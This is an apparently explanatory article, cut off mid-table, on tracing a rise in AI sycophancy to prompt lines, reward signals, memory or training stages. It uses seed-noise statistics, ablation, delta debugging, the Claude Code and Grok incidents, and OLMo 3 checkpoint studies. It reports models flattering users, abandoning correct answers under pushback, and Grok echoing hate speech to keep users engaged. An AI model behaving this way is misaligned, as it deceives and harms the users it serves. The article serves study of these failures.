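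The two methods did about equally well overall on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had more of its hypotheses accepted. It described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder method identified the pipe and hyphen characters that form a table. For a shift in personality, the more abstract description is probably more useful.

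Diffing might well have detected the April flattery if the prompts had included people sharing plans, feelings and drafts, but it would not have shown which component caused it. A useful control is to run the same search on two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, because any differences between them come from training noise. A hypothesis that passes this control can then become a metric with a written definition and new prompts.

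### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the old model's true rate is 3% and the new one's is 6%, like the effect of U alone in the invented bundle. To tell whether these two checkpoints differ, the developer needs enough prompts to rule out a lucky draw. With the usual 5% threshold for false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number for each model is approximately:

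n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94] / 0.03² ≈ 750

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a yes-or-no result at each rate. The formula divides by the squared difference, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

The 750 prompts have to be independent. If the set contains 75 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and the correlation between results for the same scenario is 0.5, the set is only as informative as about 136 independent prompts. Similarly, sampling ten answers to each prompt gives a more precise rate for those prompts but adds little information about prompts outside the test.

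Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because some prompts elicit flattery from almost any model. Suppose both models are sycophantic on 2% of prompts, only the old one on another 1%, and only the new one on another 4%. The old model's rate is still 3% and the new model's is still 6%, but prompts on which the models behave alike contribute nothing to the difference, so about 430 shared prompts give the same 80% power. The analysis has to compare the models prompt by prompt, for example with McNemar's test, which compares the 4% with the 1%.

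### Why one training run is not enough

These calculations can show that two checkpoints behave differently. Attributing the difference to a component usually also requires showing that the training recipe tends to produce more sycophancy with the component than without it. Repeating a recipe with a new seed changes the order of the examples, the starting values of any newly added weights and the responses the model samples during reinforcement learning. The resulting model will be somewhat different, and a single run cannot show how different.

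For a rate averaged over s seeds, with n independent prompts for each, the variance is:

Var = (seed variance)/s + (sampling variance)/(s n)

Suppose the true rate is 6% and the standard deviation between seeds is 2 percentage points. The seed variance is then 2² = 4 squared percentage points, and the sampling variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 100² × 0.06 × 0.94 = 564. With one seed and 1,000 prompts, the total variance is 4 + 564/1,000 = 4.564, so the standard error is about 2.1 points. The last column below compares this recipe with one whose true rate is 3%, using the same number of seeds and prompts for each.

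| Seeds per recipe | Prompts per seed | Standard error at 6% | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely helps, because the seed variance is still 4. With one seed per configuration, a real three-point effect is only as large as its standard error. With three seeds, the developer would detect it less than half the time, and reaching 80% power requires about eight. Power with few seeds is even lower in practice, because the developer has to estimate the seed variance from the same few runs. Detecting interactions requires still more runs, because each interaction estimate combines the scores of several configurations.

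The old recipe also needs repeated runs, because the released old model came from a single seed. Reusing the same 1,000 prompts for every seed is fine for comparing recipes on those prompts, but the formula then understates the uncertainty about other prompts. A change to the system prompt needs no retraining, so more test prompts are enough to determine its effect on a given checkpoint.

Large shifts are easier to distinguish from noise. In the invented example, the whole bundle raised sycophancy by 27 points, which seed noise of 2 points could not plausibly explain. The noise matters more when the developer tries to divide the 27 points among components that each account for a few.

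### How much repeated runs differ

Published measurements of noise from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports some of the smallest, for the accuracy of coding models after reinforcement learning. The standard deviation across three seeds was less than 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.0 point for one reinforcement learning method, but all three runs began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so this figure excludes any noise from supervised fine-tuning. In *PRIOR* (2026), the same reinforcement learning recipe had a standard deviation of 0.19 points from one starting model and 1.08 from another, so a developer cannot assume the noise stays the same when a component changes the starting model.

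Much larger differences also occur. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, its average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 seeds for each recipe. That figure is rough, because three runs give only an imprecise estimate of the true spread. Their estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

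Most of these studies measured accuracy, and there is less evidence on personality and other behaviour. Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each of their fine-tuned models. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although randomness in the answers also contributed to that gap. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a Turkish model with 151 million weights, three seeds of the released recipe had deflection rates of 4.2%, 8.8% and 9.1%. Their standard deviation is about 2.7 points, somewhat above the 2 points in the example, but such a small model may be a poor guide to commercial assistants.

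Noise can also differ greatly between metrics on the same models. In the three Greek runs, the models always reasoned in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the required final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A developer has to measure how much the sycophancy metric varies between seeds, because a stable score on mathematics or tone is little evidence that the sycophancy score is stable too.

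Schreiber and Goldstein found that the choice of seed could change whether an effect was statistically significant. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, and compared each with a control trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more harmful with both seeds, and three with only one. On a ten-point scale, the increase for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. Harmfulness rose in both runs, so their results are more alike than the significance tests alone would indicate. Reporting each run's effect is more informative than counting how many passed the threshold.

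### Testing many metrics

A release review may cover many behaviours, such as flattery, tone, refusals and answer length. If nothing has changed and the developer tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The developer then tests each metric at 0.25%, and distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 6% takes about 1,400 independent prompts per model instead of 750.

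Correcting for every metric can hide real harm, so it makes sense to choose one or two main metrics before seeing the results and use the others to find leads. The developer can then test those leads on new prompts. Model diffing needs the same treatment because it can produce dozens of hypotheses from one set of answers.

Testing a model on new prompts cannot correct for an unusual training run, which may shift several metrics at once. For example, the low-scoring Greek run did much worse on logic and also left out the required final line far more often. Worrying shifts in two metrics from one checkpoint are therefore weaker evidence about a recipe than a rise in the same metric in two separately trained models.

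## Adding or removing one change at a time

Once a developer has a sycophancy metric and knows how noisy it is, the simplest way to look for a cause is to switch one component on or off and measure again. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

An add-one test compares the old model with the old model plus one component, and shows whether that component is safe to add. A leave-one-out test, which engineers often call an ablation, compares the full bundle with the bundle minus one component, and shows whether removing that component would fix the release. Sequential addition starts with the old model and adds components one after another until the bundle is complete. Each step attributes the change in score to the component just added, so the result describes how the shift built up in that particular order.

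### Three answers for one bundle

In the invented bundle of a reward signal (U), fresher data (D) and a prompt line (P), sycophancy rose from 3% to 30%, a shift of 27 points. The same eight scores give these effects, in percentage points:

| Component | Add-one | Leave-one-out | In the order U, D, P | In the order P, D, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6 − 3 = 3 | 30 − 7 = 23 | 3 | 23 |
| D | 4 − 3 = 1 | 30 − 16 = 14 | 4 | 2 |
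| P | 5 − 3 = 2 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 57 | 27 | 27 |

The add-one total falls far short of 27 because the old model plus one component contains no interactions. The leave-one-out total is more than twice the shift because it counts each pair's interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times (6 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 57). For example, removing U from the bundle also removes every interaction that involves U, so its 23 points consist of 3 for U itself, 3 for its interaction with D, 8 for its interaction with P and 9 for the three-way interaction. The developer would gain 23 points by withdrawing U and keeping the rest, but 23 is not U's share of the shift.

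Removing a component with a large leave-one-out effect may not bring the metric within its limit, which is 8% in this example. The bundle still scores 10% without P and 16% without D, so U is the only component whose removal alone would let the bundle pass review.

Leave-one-out tests can also miss a harmful component. Suppose two reward signals each raise sycophancy from 3% to 30% alone, and using both also gives 30%. Removing either one leaves the score at 30%, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. *Multi-Axis Agent Bisection* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a similar case in which engineers separately revert an AI agent's model, prompt and search index, and none of these rollbacks helps. The post attributes the failure to an interaction between the new model and a new tool description, but if the failure had needed both, reverting the model would have ended it. When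 no individual rollback helps, either the remaining changes can cause the failure without the reverted one, or the cause is something nobody has rolled back.

Testing each component both ways, by adding it alone and by removing it alone, guards against this. For k components it takes 2k + 2 configurations, which is all eight for a bundle of three but only 22 of 1,024 for a bundle of ten. The gap between a component's two effects is the sum of all its interactions, which for U is 23 − 3 = 20 points. A gap of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel out.

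In sequential addition, the measured effects always add up to the total shift, since each step starts where the last one ended. However, the method assigns each interaction to whichever component involved is added last. U gets 3 points if the developer adds it first and 23 if it is added last. If a company shipped the changes one by one, the sequence accurately records what happened at each release, but it does not show that the last change was worse than the others. One remedy is to average each component's effect over all possible orders.

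Every leave-one-out effect uses the full bundle's score, so if the bundle's only training run happened to score four points too high, all the effects would be four points too large. It therefore makes sense to train the full bundle more times than each of the other configurations. If all configurations are equally noisy, the most efficient choice for k components is about √k times as many runs, or roughly three times as many for a bundle of ten. The same applies to the old model in add-one tests.

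### Bisection and delta debugging

Testing components one at a time is slow when the list is long. A well-known shortcut among programmers is bisection, which repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain the fault. Cox (2024), in *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes*, retells how Roy Weil used it to find one bad card in a deck of about a thousand punched cards in ten runs. Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's code, has a command for bisection. The user names a version that works and a later one that doesn't, and the command picks versions in between to test. With 675 versions left, about ten more steps are needed, according to Git's manual.

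Bisection works because the versions form a sequence, each containing all the earlier changes. The components of a bundle have no such order, and if a developer imposes one, the result depends on it. In the order U, D, P, the invented bundle first exceeds its limit when D is added, so bisection identifies D, even though D has the smallest add-one and leave-one-out effects. In the order D, P, U, it identifies U.

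Failures that need a combination of changes are harder to find if the search discards half of the list at each step. Suppose a failure needs one change from each half. The first half passes its test, so the search discards it, and every later test passes too because one of the two changes is gone. Cox and his colleagues found such failures when they changed how loops work in the programming language Go. In a few cases, changing any single loop was harmless, but changing a specific pair made a test fail.

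*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging to handle failures caused by combinations of changes. It looks for a minimal failing set, a set of changes that causes the failure but no longer does if any one is removed. The method splits the changes in half and tests each half on the old version. If one half fails, the search continues inside it. If both pass, the failure requires changes from both, so the method searches each half while keeping the other applied. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes when one change is responsible, and is just under two per change in the worst case.

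Zeller tried this on a new release of the debugger GDB that no longer worked with his graphical interface for it. The release had 178,000 changed lines, which his software grouped into 8,721 changes. Testing each change separately would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests and 48 hours, and keeping related changes together, such as those in the same directory, reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours. The failure occurred because GDB's developers had replaced "arguments" with "argument list" in one message, and Zeller's interface could not parse the new wording.

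The invented bundle has two minimal failing sets, U with D (10%) and U with P (16%), although U alone passes at 6%. Suppose the search puts U in one half and D and P in the other. Both halves pass, so it keeps U on and tests D and P separately. If it tries D first, it reports U and D after only three tests, without testing U with P. If it tries P first, it reports U and P. The reported set may therefore be neither the only minimal failing set nor the most harmful one.

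Zeller suggests handling several failing sets by undoing the one found and searching again. Here that would miss the second set, because undoing both U and D leaves only P, which passes at 5%. The developer would have to undo D alone, find that U and P still fail, and search again. U belongs to both sets, which makes it the obvious component to withdraw.

Cox also found a mistake in the 1999 algorithm that matters when more than one pair of changes can cause a failure. Suppose A and D fail together, as do B and C, and the search first splits the changes into two halves, A and B in one and C and D in the other. It searches the first half with C and D both on, and can pick A. The original algorithm then searches the second half with both A and B on, and can pick C, even though A and C don't fail together. The corrected algorithm keeps only A on during the second search, so it finds D.

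Delta debugging treats each result as a pass or a fail, so a noisy score can make it search the wrong set of changes. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 2 percentage points in every configuration, and the developer trains each configuration once and tests it on enough prompts that other noise is negligible. U alone would then wrongly fail about 16% of the time, D with P would wrongly fail about 31% of the time, and U with D would wrongly pass about 16% of the time. The chance that all three results are right is only 49%.

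Cox describes a search that ended at a simple, correct loop in a cryptography package because a test was failing randomly. His tool now runs every test at least twice by default and stops if the results disagree. More reruns don't fully solve the problem. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, a paper on automated testing at Google, reports that the accuracy of ordinary bisection levels off as the number of reruns grows, while the computation required keeps rising.

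*Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the probability that each version introduced a harmful change and updates it after every test. In one example, four versions are equally likely to have introduced the change, and a test fails 80% of the time with the change and 20% of the time without it. If the test fails on the second-oldest version, the probability that the change arrived in that version or the oldest one rises from 50% to 80%. The method handles noisy tests well but assumes a single change point in an ordered list, so it can't search for combinations of changes. For a trained component, each repeated test also requires a new training run.

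Some configurations can't be tested. For example, a prompt line that tells the model how to use a memory tool makes little sense if the tool is off. Zeller counts such results as unresolved, not as passes or failures, and recommends grouping changes that depend on each other. The Git manual suggests skipping a version that won't run or temporarily patching it, but warns that skipping a version next to the one that introduced the problem leaves it unclear which of them introduced it.

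Delta debugging is most practical for system prompts, which may have hundreds of lines that an engineer can switch off without retraining. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples in prompts.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Deleting a prompt line also shortens the prompt and moves the surrounding text, either of which could affect the output. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) checked for such effects in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They gave two open models the sum 3 + 2 with every combination of optional instructions and examples, a total of 8,192 prompts. One optional instruction was a single underscore, which let them measure whether adding meaningless text affected the answer.

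A system prompt line can be tested with three versions of the prompt: one with the line, one without it, and one with neutral text of about the same length in its place. If the last two score the same, the change in length probably doesn't matter. The neutral text should be unrelated to the behaviour being measured. A sentence about date formats might do, but an instruction not to flatter would be a new component with its own effect.

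Removing training data raises a similar problem, since a model trained on fewer examples also gets less training. To measure the effect of the examples' content, the developer should replace them with the same amount of other data, perhaps from the previous release, and keep the number of training steps the same. To learn how the release would have turned out if nobody had collected the examples, the developer should remove them without replacing them.

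When a developer removes a reward signal, the leave-one-out effect depends on what happens to that signal's weight. In the earlier dilution example, the primary signal and three new signals each had a weight of 0.25, and the trained model flattered in 23.2% of its responses. If the developer removes one new signal and gives its weight back to the primary signal, the formula predicts 10.0%, so the effect is 13.2 points. If the developer drops the weight instead, the formula predicts 15.5%, and the effect is 7.7 points.

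The developer sometimes has to retune the rest of the bundle, because reward multipliers, learning rates and neighbouring prompt lines may suit the complete bundle but work badly without one of its parts. The developer should keep these settings fixed to explain the release as it was, but retuning is better for deciding what to ship instead, because nobody would release the remaining components with unsuitable settings. Retuning is also necessary if the removal breaks training, since a broken model's sycophancy score is little evidence of what the missing component did. Each configuration should get the same amount of tuning, and the developer should not tune on the sycophancy metric itself, because that could hide the effect.

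Prompts need retuning when the model changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Vonk (2026), in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*, describes the routine recommended by Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code: delete the whole prompt for each new model, use the product, and restore a line only if the model repeatedly fails in the same way. This has an advantage over removing one line at a time, because when two lines do the same job, each looks useless while the other is there. But the routine relies on people noticing failures during ordinary work, and they could easily miss a small rise in flattery.

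### The Claude Code investigation

The prompt, the settings and the software around the model are sensible places to start, because the developer can test them all on the same weights. If restoring the old prompt and settings removes the shift, the developer may not need to retrain anything.

Even so, such causes can be hard to find. The three changes that Anthropic blamed for the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 divide the period as follows:

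| Period in 2026 | Medium reasoning effort by default | Caching bug | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed frozen. In tests before release, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Many complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic had misjudged how much they would mind.

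The second change was meant to save money and time by deleting Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch it.

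Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing versions built for outside users. Because of this interaction, a leave-one-out test of the faulty code with the display change on would have shown little or no effect in those sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and it now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

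Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the decline looked broad but inconsistent. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. Such an audit can help date a shift, but several changes may fit the dates. Comparing sessions that had been idle for over an hour with other sessions, before and after 26 March, would have tested for the bug more specifically. The two kinds of session may always have differed, but a sudden widening of the gap on that date would point to the bug, since the new effort setting had already been in place for three weeks.

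Anthropic released the length limits, one of several measures to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy, on the same day as the model. Complaints from users who switched to Opus 4.7 that day could therefore have been due to either the model or the prompt. When the company later deleted prompt lines one at a time, the 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the problem was not specific to the new model.

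This leave-one-out test is the best-documented part of the investigation, but the published evidence is thin. Anthropic does not give the margin of error or say how many lines and evaluations it tried. Testing 40 lines on 20 evaluations, for example, would produce about 40 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold even if no line had any effect. A drop in two models makes chance a less likely cause, although both presumably answered the same questions. Repeating the test on new tasks would be more convincing.

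InfoQ also mentions a user who wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, which the user attributed to the prompt and the model's training. The article treats the resulting improvement as confirmation of the company's diagnosis, but it is weak confirmation because the script added several reminders at once, which could have helped regardless of what caused the problem.

### Grok's three lines

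In July 2025, xAI carried out a similar investigation of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the company's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI named three lines as responsible. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

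According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce the user's existing leanings, including hate speech in the same thread. It singled out the instruction to follow the user's tone, which it said made Grok prioritize earlier posts in the thread. This mechanism is plausible, and xAI could test the actual model, but its statement gave no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether removing one line reduced the hateful replies by a tenth or eliminated them.

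xAI also did not say in its statement whether any of the lines was sufficient alone. The tone instruction may have caused nearly all the harm, or it may have been harmful only when another line told Grok not to worry about causing offence. Including or omitting each of the three lines gives only eight possible prompts, so xAI could have run all of them on the same posts and published a table like the one for the invented bundle. The posts would have to include threads with extremist content, because a line that makes the model imitate its surroundings might look harmless on ordinary threads.

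It would also help to know how the old instructions behaved with an earlier version of Grok. xAI called them "deprecated", which suggests it had used them before. If an older model followed them without producing such replies, changes to the model since then were part of the cause, even though removing the lines was the quickest fix. A leave-one-out test on the current model cannot detect this, because the model is the same in both configurations.

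### Replaying conversations with memory on and off

Memory is another component that a developer can switch off without retraining, and OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. A developer can test its effect by replaying the same conversations with memory on and off. Comparing users who have memory on with users who have turned it off would not isolate that effect, because the two groups may talk about different things.

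The developer collects conversations from consenting or invented users and saves each user's memory as it was at the time. The model answers each message twice, once with the memory and once without, with the same checkpoint, system prompt and other settings. A judge scores both answers without knowing which is which, and the developer compares each pair of scores. Messages from one user share a single memory, so the number of users matters more than the number of messages.

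For the memory feature too, the developer has to decide what "off" means. Removing the stored memories shows the effect of having them. Replacing them with the same amount of neutral information, such as the user's preferred units and file formats, shows whether their content matters or only the extra text. Turning the whole feature off may also remove instructions about how to use memory, which could have their own effect.

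The judge should see the user's stored information in both cases. If the memory records that the user is a trained electrician, the assistant may reasonably raise fewer objections to a wiring plan. A judge who doesn't know this could mistake appropriate personalisation for flattery.

Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to the assistant's original answers. One option is to keep the recorded conversation and regenerate only the last answer. But if memory was on during the recording, the earlier answers may already reflect it, so some of its influence remains even when the last answer is regenerated without memory. The alternative is to have another model play the user in separate conversations with and without memory. This captures effects that build up over many turns, but the results depend on how realistically that model imitates a person.

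To find out whether an update made memory more harmful, the developer has to replay the conversations with and without memory in the old model as well as the new one. Suppose memory raises sycophancy from 3% to 4% in the old model and from 10% to 16% in the new one. Memory adds one percentage point in the old model and six in the new one, so the interaction between memory and the rest of the update is five points. Both models should first use the same stored memories. If the update also changed which memories the assistant saves, a further test can give the new model the memories each version would have saved.

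An average over all users can hide a serious problem. If memory raises sycophancy from 5% to 25% for one user in twenty and has no effect on the rest, the overall rate rises by only one point. The developer should decide in advance which groups to examine separately, such as people whose stored memories include emotional difficulties or strong personal beliefs. Memory could have harmed some of these users in April 2025 even if it had no broad effect.

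## Tracing a shift to a training stage and its data

Switching off memory or a prompt line takes minutes, but leaving out a dataset requires retraining the model. A developer who saved a checkpoint after each training stage can first narrow the search by running the same sycophancy test on every checkpoint and subtracting each score from the next.

### Comparing checkpoints

For a model that went through SFT, preference training and RL in that order, the change since the base model splits into three parts:

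y(RL) − y(base) = [y(SFT) − y(base)] + [y(preference) − y(SFT)] + [y(RL) − y(preference)]

This is sequential addition applied to whole stages instead of components, so each difference depends on the stages before it. For example, the same RL stage can add many more percentage points of flattery if the model already flatters more often when the stage begins. New SFT data could therefore make an unchanged RL stage look more harmful.

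A stage is also different from a component of an update, because the old model usually went through the same stages. Explaining a shift between two releases takes the checkpoints of both, as in this invented example:

| | After SFT | After RL | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 8% | 3% | −5 points |
| New release | 9% | 10% | +1 point |

Comparing checkpoints from both releases attributes one point of the seven-point rise in sycophancy to SFT and six to RL. During RL, sycophancy fell five points in the old release but rose one point in the new one. The new release's checkpoints alone would make RL look unimportant, since the model had nearly all of its sycophancy before that stage. In May 2025, OpenAI suggested a similar cause for its April update, which it believed had weakened the reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of the six points could still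 come from the new SFT checkpoint, if RL is less effective at reducing sycophancy when it starts from there. Running the old RL recipe on the new SFT checkpoint would test this.

### Two findings about OLMo 3

Outsiders can compare stages only when a developer publishes the intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Two studies from 2026 tested these checkpoints and reached different conclusions about where the model's sycophancy came from.

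In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the open model families OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. One test, SycEval, uses 500 maths problems and 500 medical questions. When the tested model answers correctly, another model writes four versions of a rebuttal in favour of a specific wrong answer: a plain statement, a claim to be an expert, a supporting argument and an invented citation. The tested model gets each version both as a reply to its answer and as a note before a fresh copy of the question. The score is the share of these trials in which a correct answer becomes a wrong one.

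Each prompt in the opinion test gives a user's background and views, followed by a choice between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of the model's clear answers that agree with the user, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT, the remaining test, measures how much a model protects the user's self-image. It includes requests for advice and posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT-4o checks whether each response validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. After SFT, OLMo 3 validated the user in 83.9% of its answers to open-ended advice questions, compared with 19.3% for human respondents.

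In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured something narrower, how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and objected to the model's correct answers in 11 ways that didn't name another answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The SFT checkpoint abandoned its answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%. RL then changed the rate little.

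The scores for OLMo 3 at each stage, in percent, are:

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, all questions (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, maths only | 76.8 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| SycEval, medicine only | 84.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Opinion test | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, average of four rates | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
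| Objection without an alternative (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer | not tested | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |

The 92% figure compares the levels of two scores and doesn't measure how much SFT contributed. On the opinion test, for example, a neutral model would score 50%, which is more than half of OLMo 3's final score. OLMo 3 gained 21.9 points on this test after pretraining, and 11.7 of them came from RL, the last stage.

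The ELEPHANT average also hides large changes that partly cancel. On the Reddit posts, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the author 13.6 points more often, avoid direct guidance 18.1 points more often, and accept the author's framing 17.2 points less often. Of these three rates, the average includes only the first.

Scores for the base model are especially uncertain because it often fails to give a usable answer. Only 15% to 36% of the OLMo 3 base model's responses were coherent, depending on the set of prompts. Its ELEPHANT score is 52.9% if only coherent responses are counted and 36.9% if all are, so the increase during SFT is 31 points by the first method and 47 by the second.

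### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some objections name a wrong answer and others don't. When Blank and colleagues tried six objections that named one, the SFT checkpoint gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO could raise the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. They consider the choice of objection unimportant for their findings because it mostly preserved the ranking of models. But for OLMo 3, that choice determines whether DPO appears to have had any effect.

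Every rebuttal in SycEval names a wrong answer, which makes that test more like the last row of the table. But lack of room for the rate to rise can't explain everything. On the maths problems, the SFT checkpoint gave in only 46.9% of the time, and DPO raised the rate by 6.6 points, compared with 19.1 points for objections without an alternative. SycEval also differs in requiring free text instead of a single letter, and half of its trials put the claim before the question, when the model has not yet given an answer.

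Deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving up an answer in conversation seem to have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, though not OLMo 3. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But the base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, while every post-trained model gave them up more often. The tendency to give up answers grew at each stage for OLMo 2, but for Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT and fell during DPO. The other two studies also found that it fell for Tülu 3 during DPO, from 50.9% to 45.1% on SycEval and from 11.4% to 7.0% under objections without an alternative. So the studies do not disagree about DPO in general.

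Yao and colleagues also separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how confident the model was in its own answer. They define the model's lead as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is how much the claim reduces this lead. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the suggested wrong one 10%, a lead of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Another gives them 98% and 0.5%, a lead of ln 196 ≈ 5.3. A push of 2.5 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. The fall in OLMo 3's SycEval score during SFT may therefore mean that the model had become more certain of its answers, not that the user's claims influenced it less.

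The choice of questions also affects comparisons between checkpoints. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 of their checkpoints answered correctly, which came to 7.3% of the MMLU test set and favoured easy facts. In a side test on 500 questions that only the SFT checkpoint had to answer correctly, that checkpoint gave in to pressure 22.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% on the shared questions. SycEval applies pressure to each checkpoint on the questions it first answered correctly, so the questions differ between stages. A checkpoint that solves harder problems than its predecessor may score worse because it is more likely to abandon those new answers under pressure.

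A third study of OLMo 3 points to an even earlier stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. The study supplied each model's first answer, a verdict on a short moral story, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. It also included a neutral user remark as a control. The control mattered because, at the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the average probability of changing the verdict was 46% even without pressure.

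At the end of that stage, a user's contrary opinion raised the probability of a change by 24 points more than the neutral remark did. The difference was 59 points only 2,000 steps into mid-training, a later part of pretraining that introduced examples of instructions and answers. Post-training then slightly lowered it for the Instruct version. The early rise is somewhat uncertain because it appeared in plain text with speaker labels, and early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the usual chat format.

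Huang and Cai also compared which stories made each checkpoint give in. For the Instruct version, the SFT checkpoint's pattern removed 53% of the error that remained in predicting the final model's pattern after accounting for responses without pressure, and the DPO checkpoint's pattern removed 92%. So a training stage can change which users run into a problem without changing the average much.

Together, these results support Blank and colleagues' claim that DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an easy, correct answer when a user objected without offering another answer, but they don't support blaming DPO for OLMo 3's sycophancy in general. A company investigating complaints of flattery would need a test of flattery, since even two tests of yielding to pushback can point to different training stages.

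### Following the rise into the preference data

A difference between two checkpoints reflects all the training between them, including the data, the objective and the settings. To separate these factors, Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 from its SFT checkpoint with altered preference data.

The original data contained about 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. This method, called delta learning, relies on the large model usually writing the better response. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 helped select better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

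| Preference data used | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
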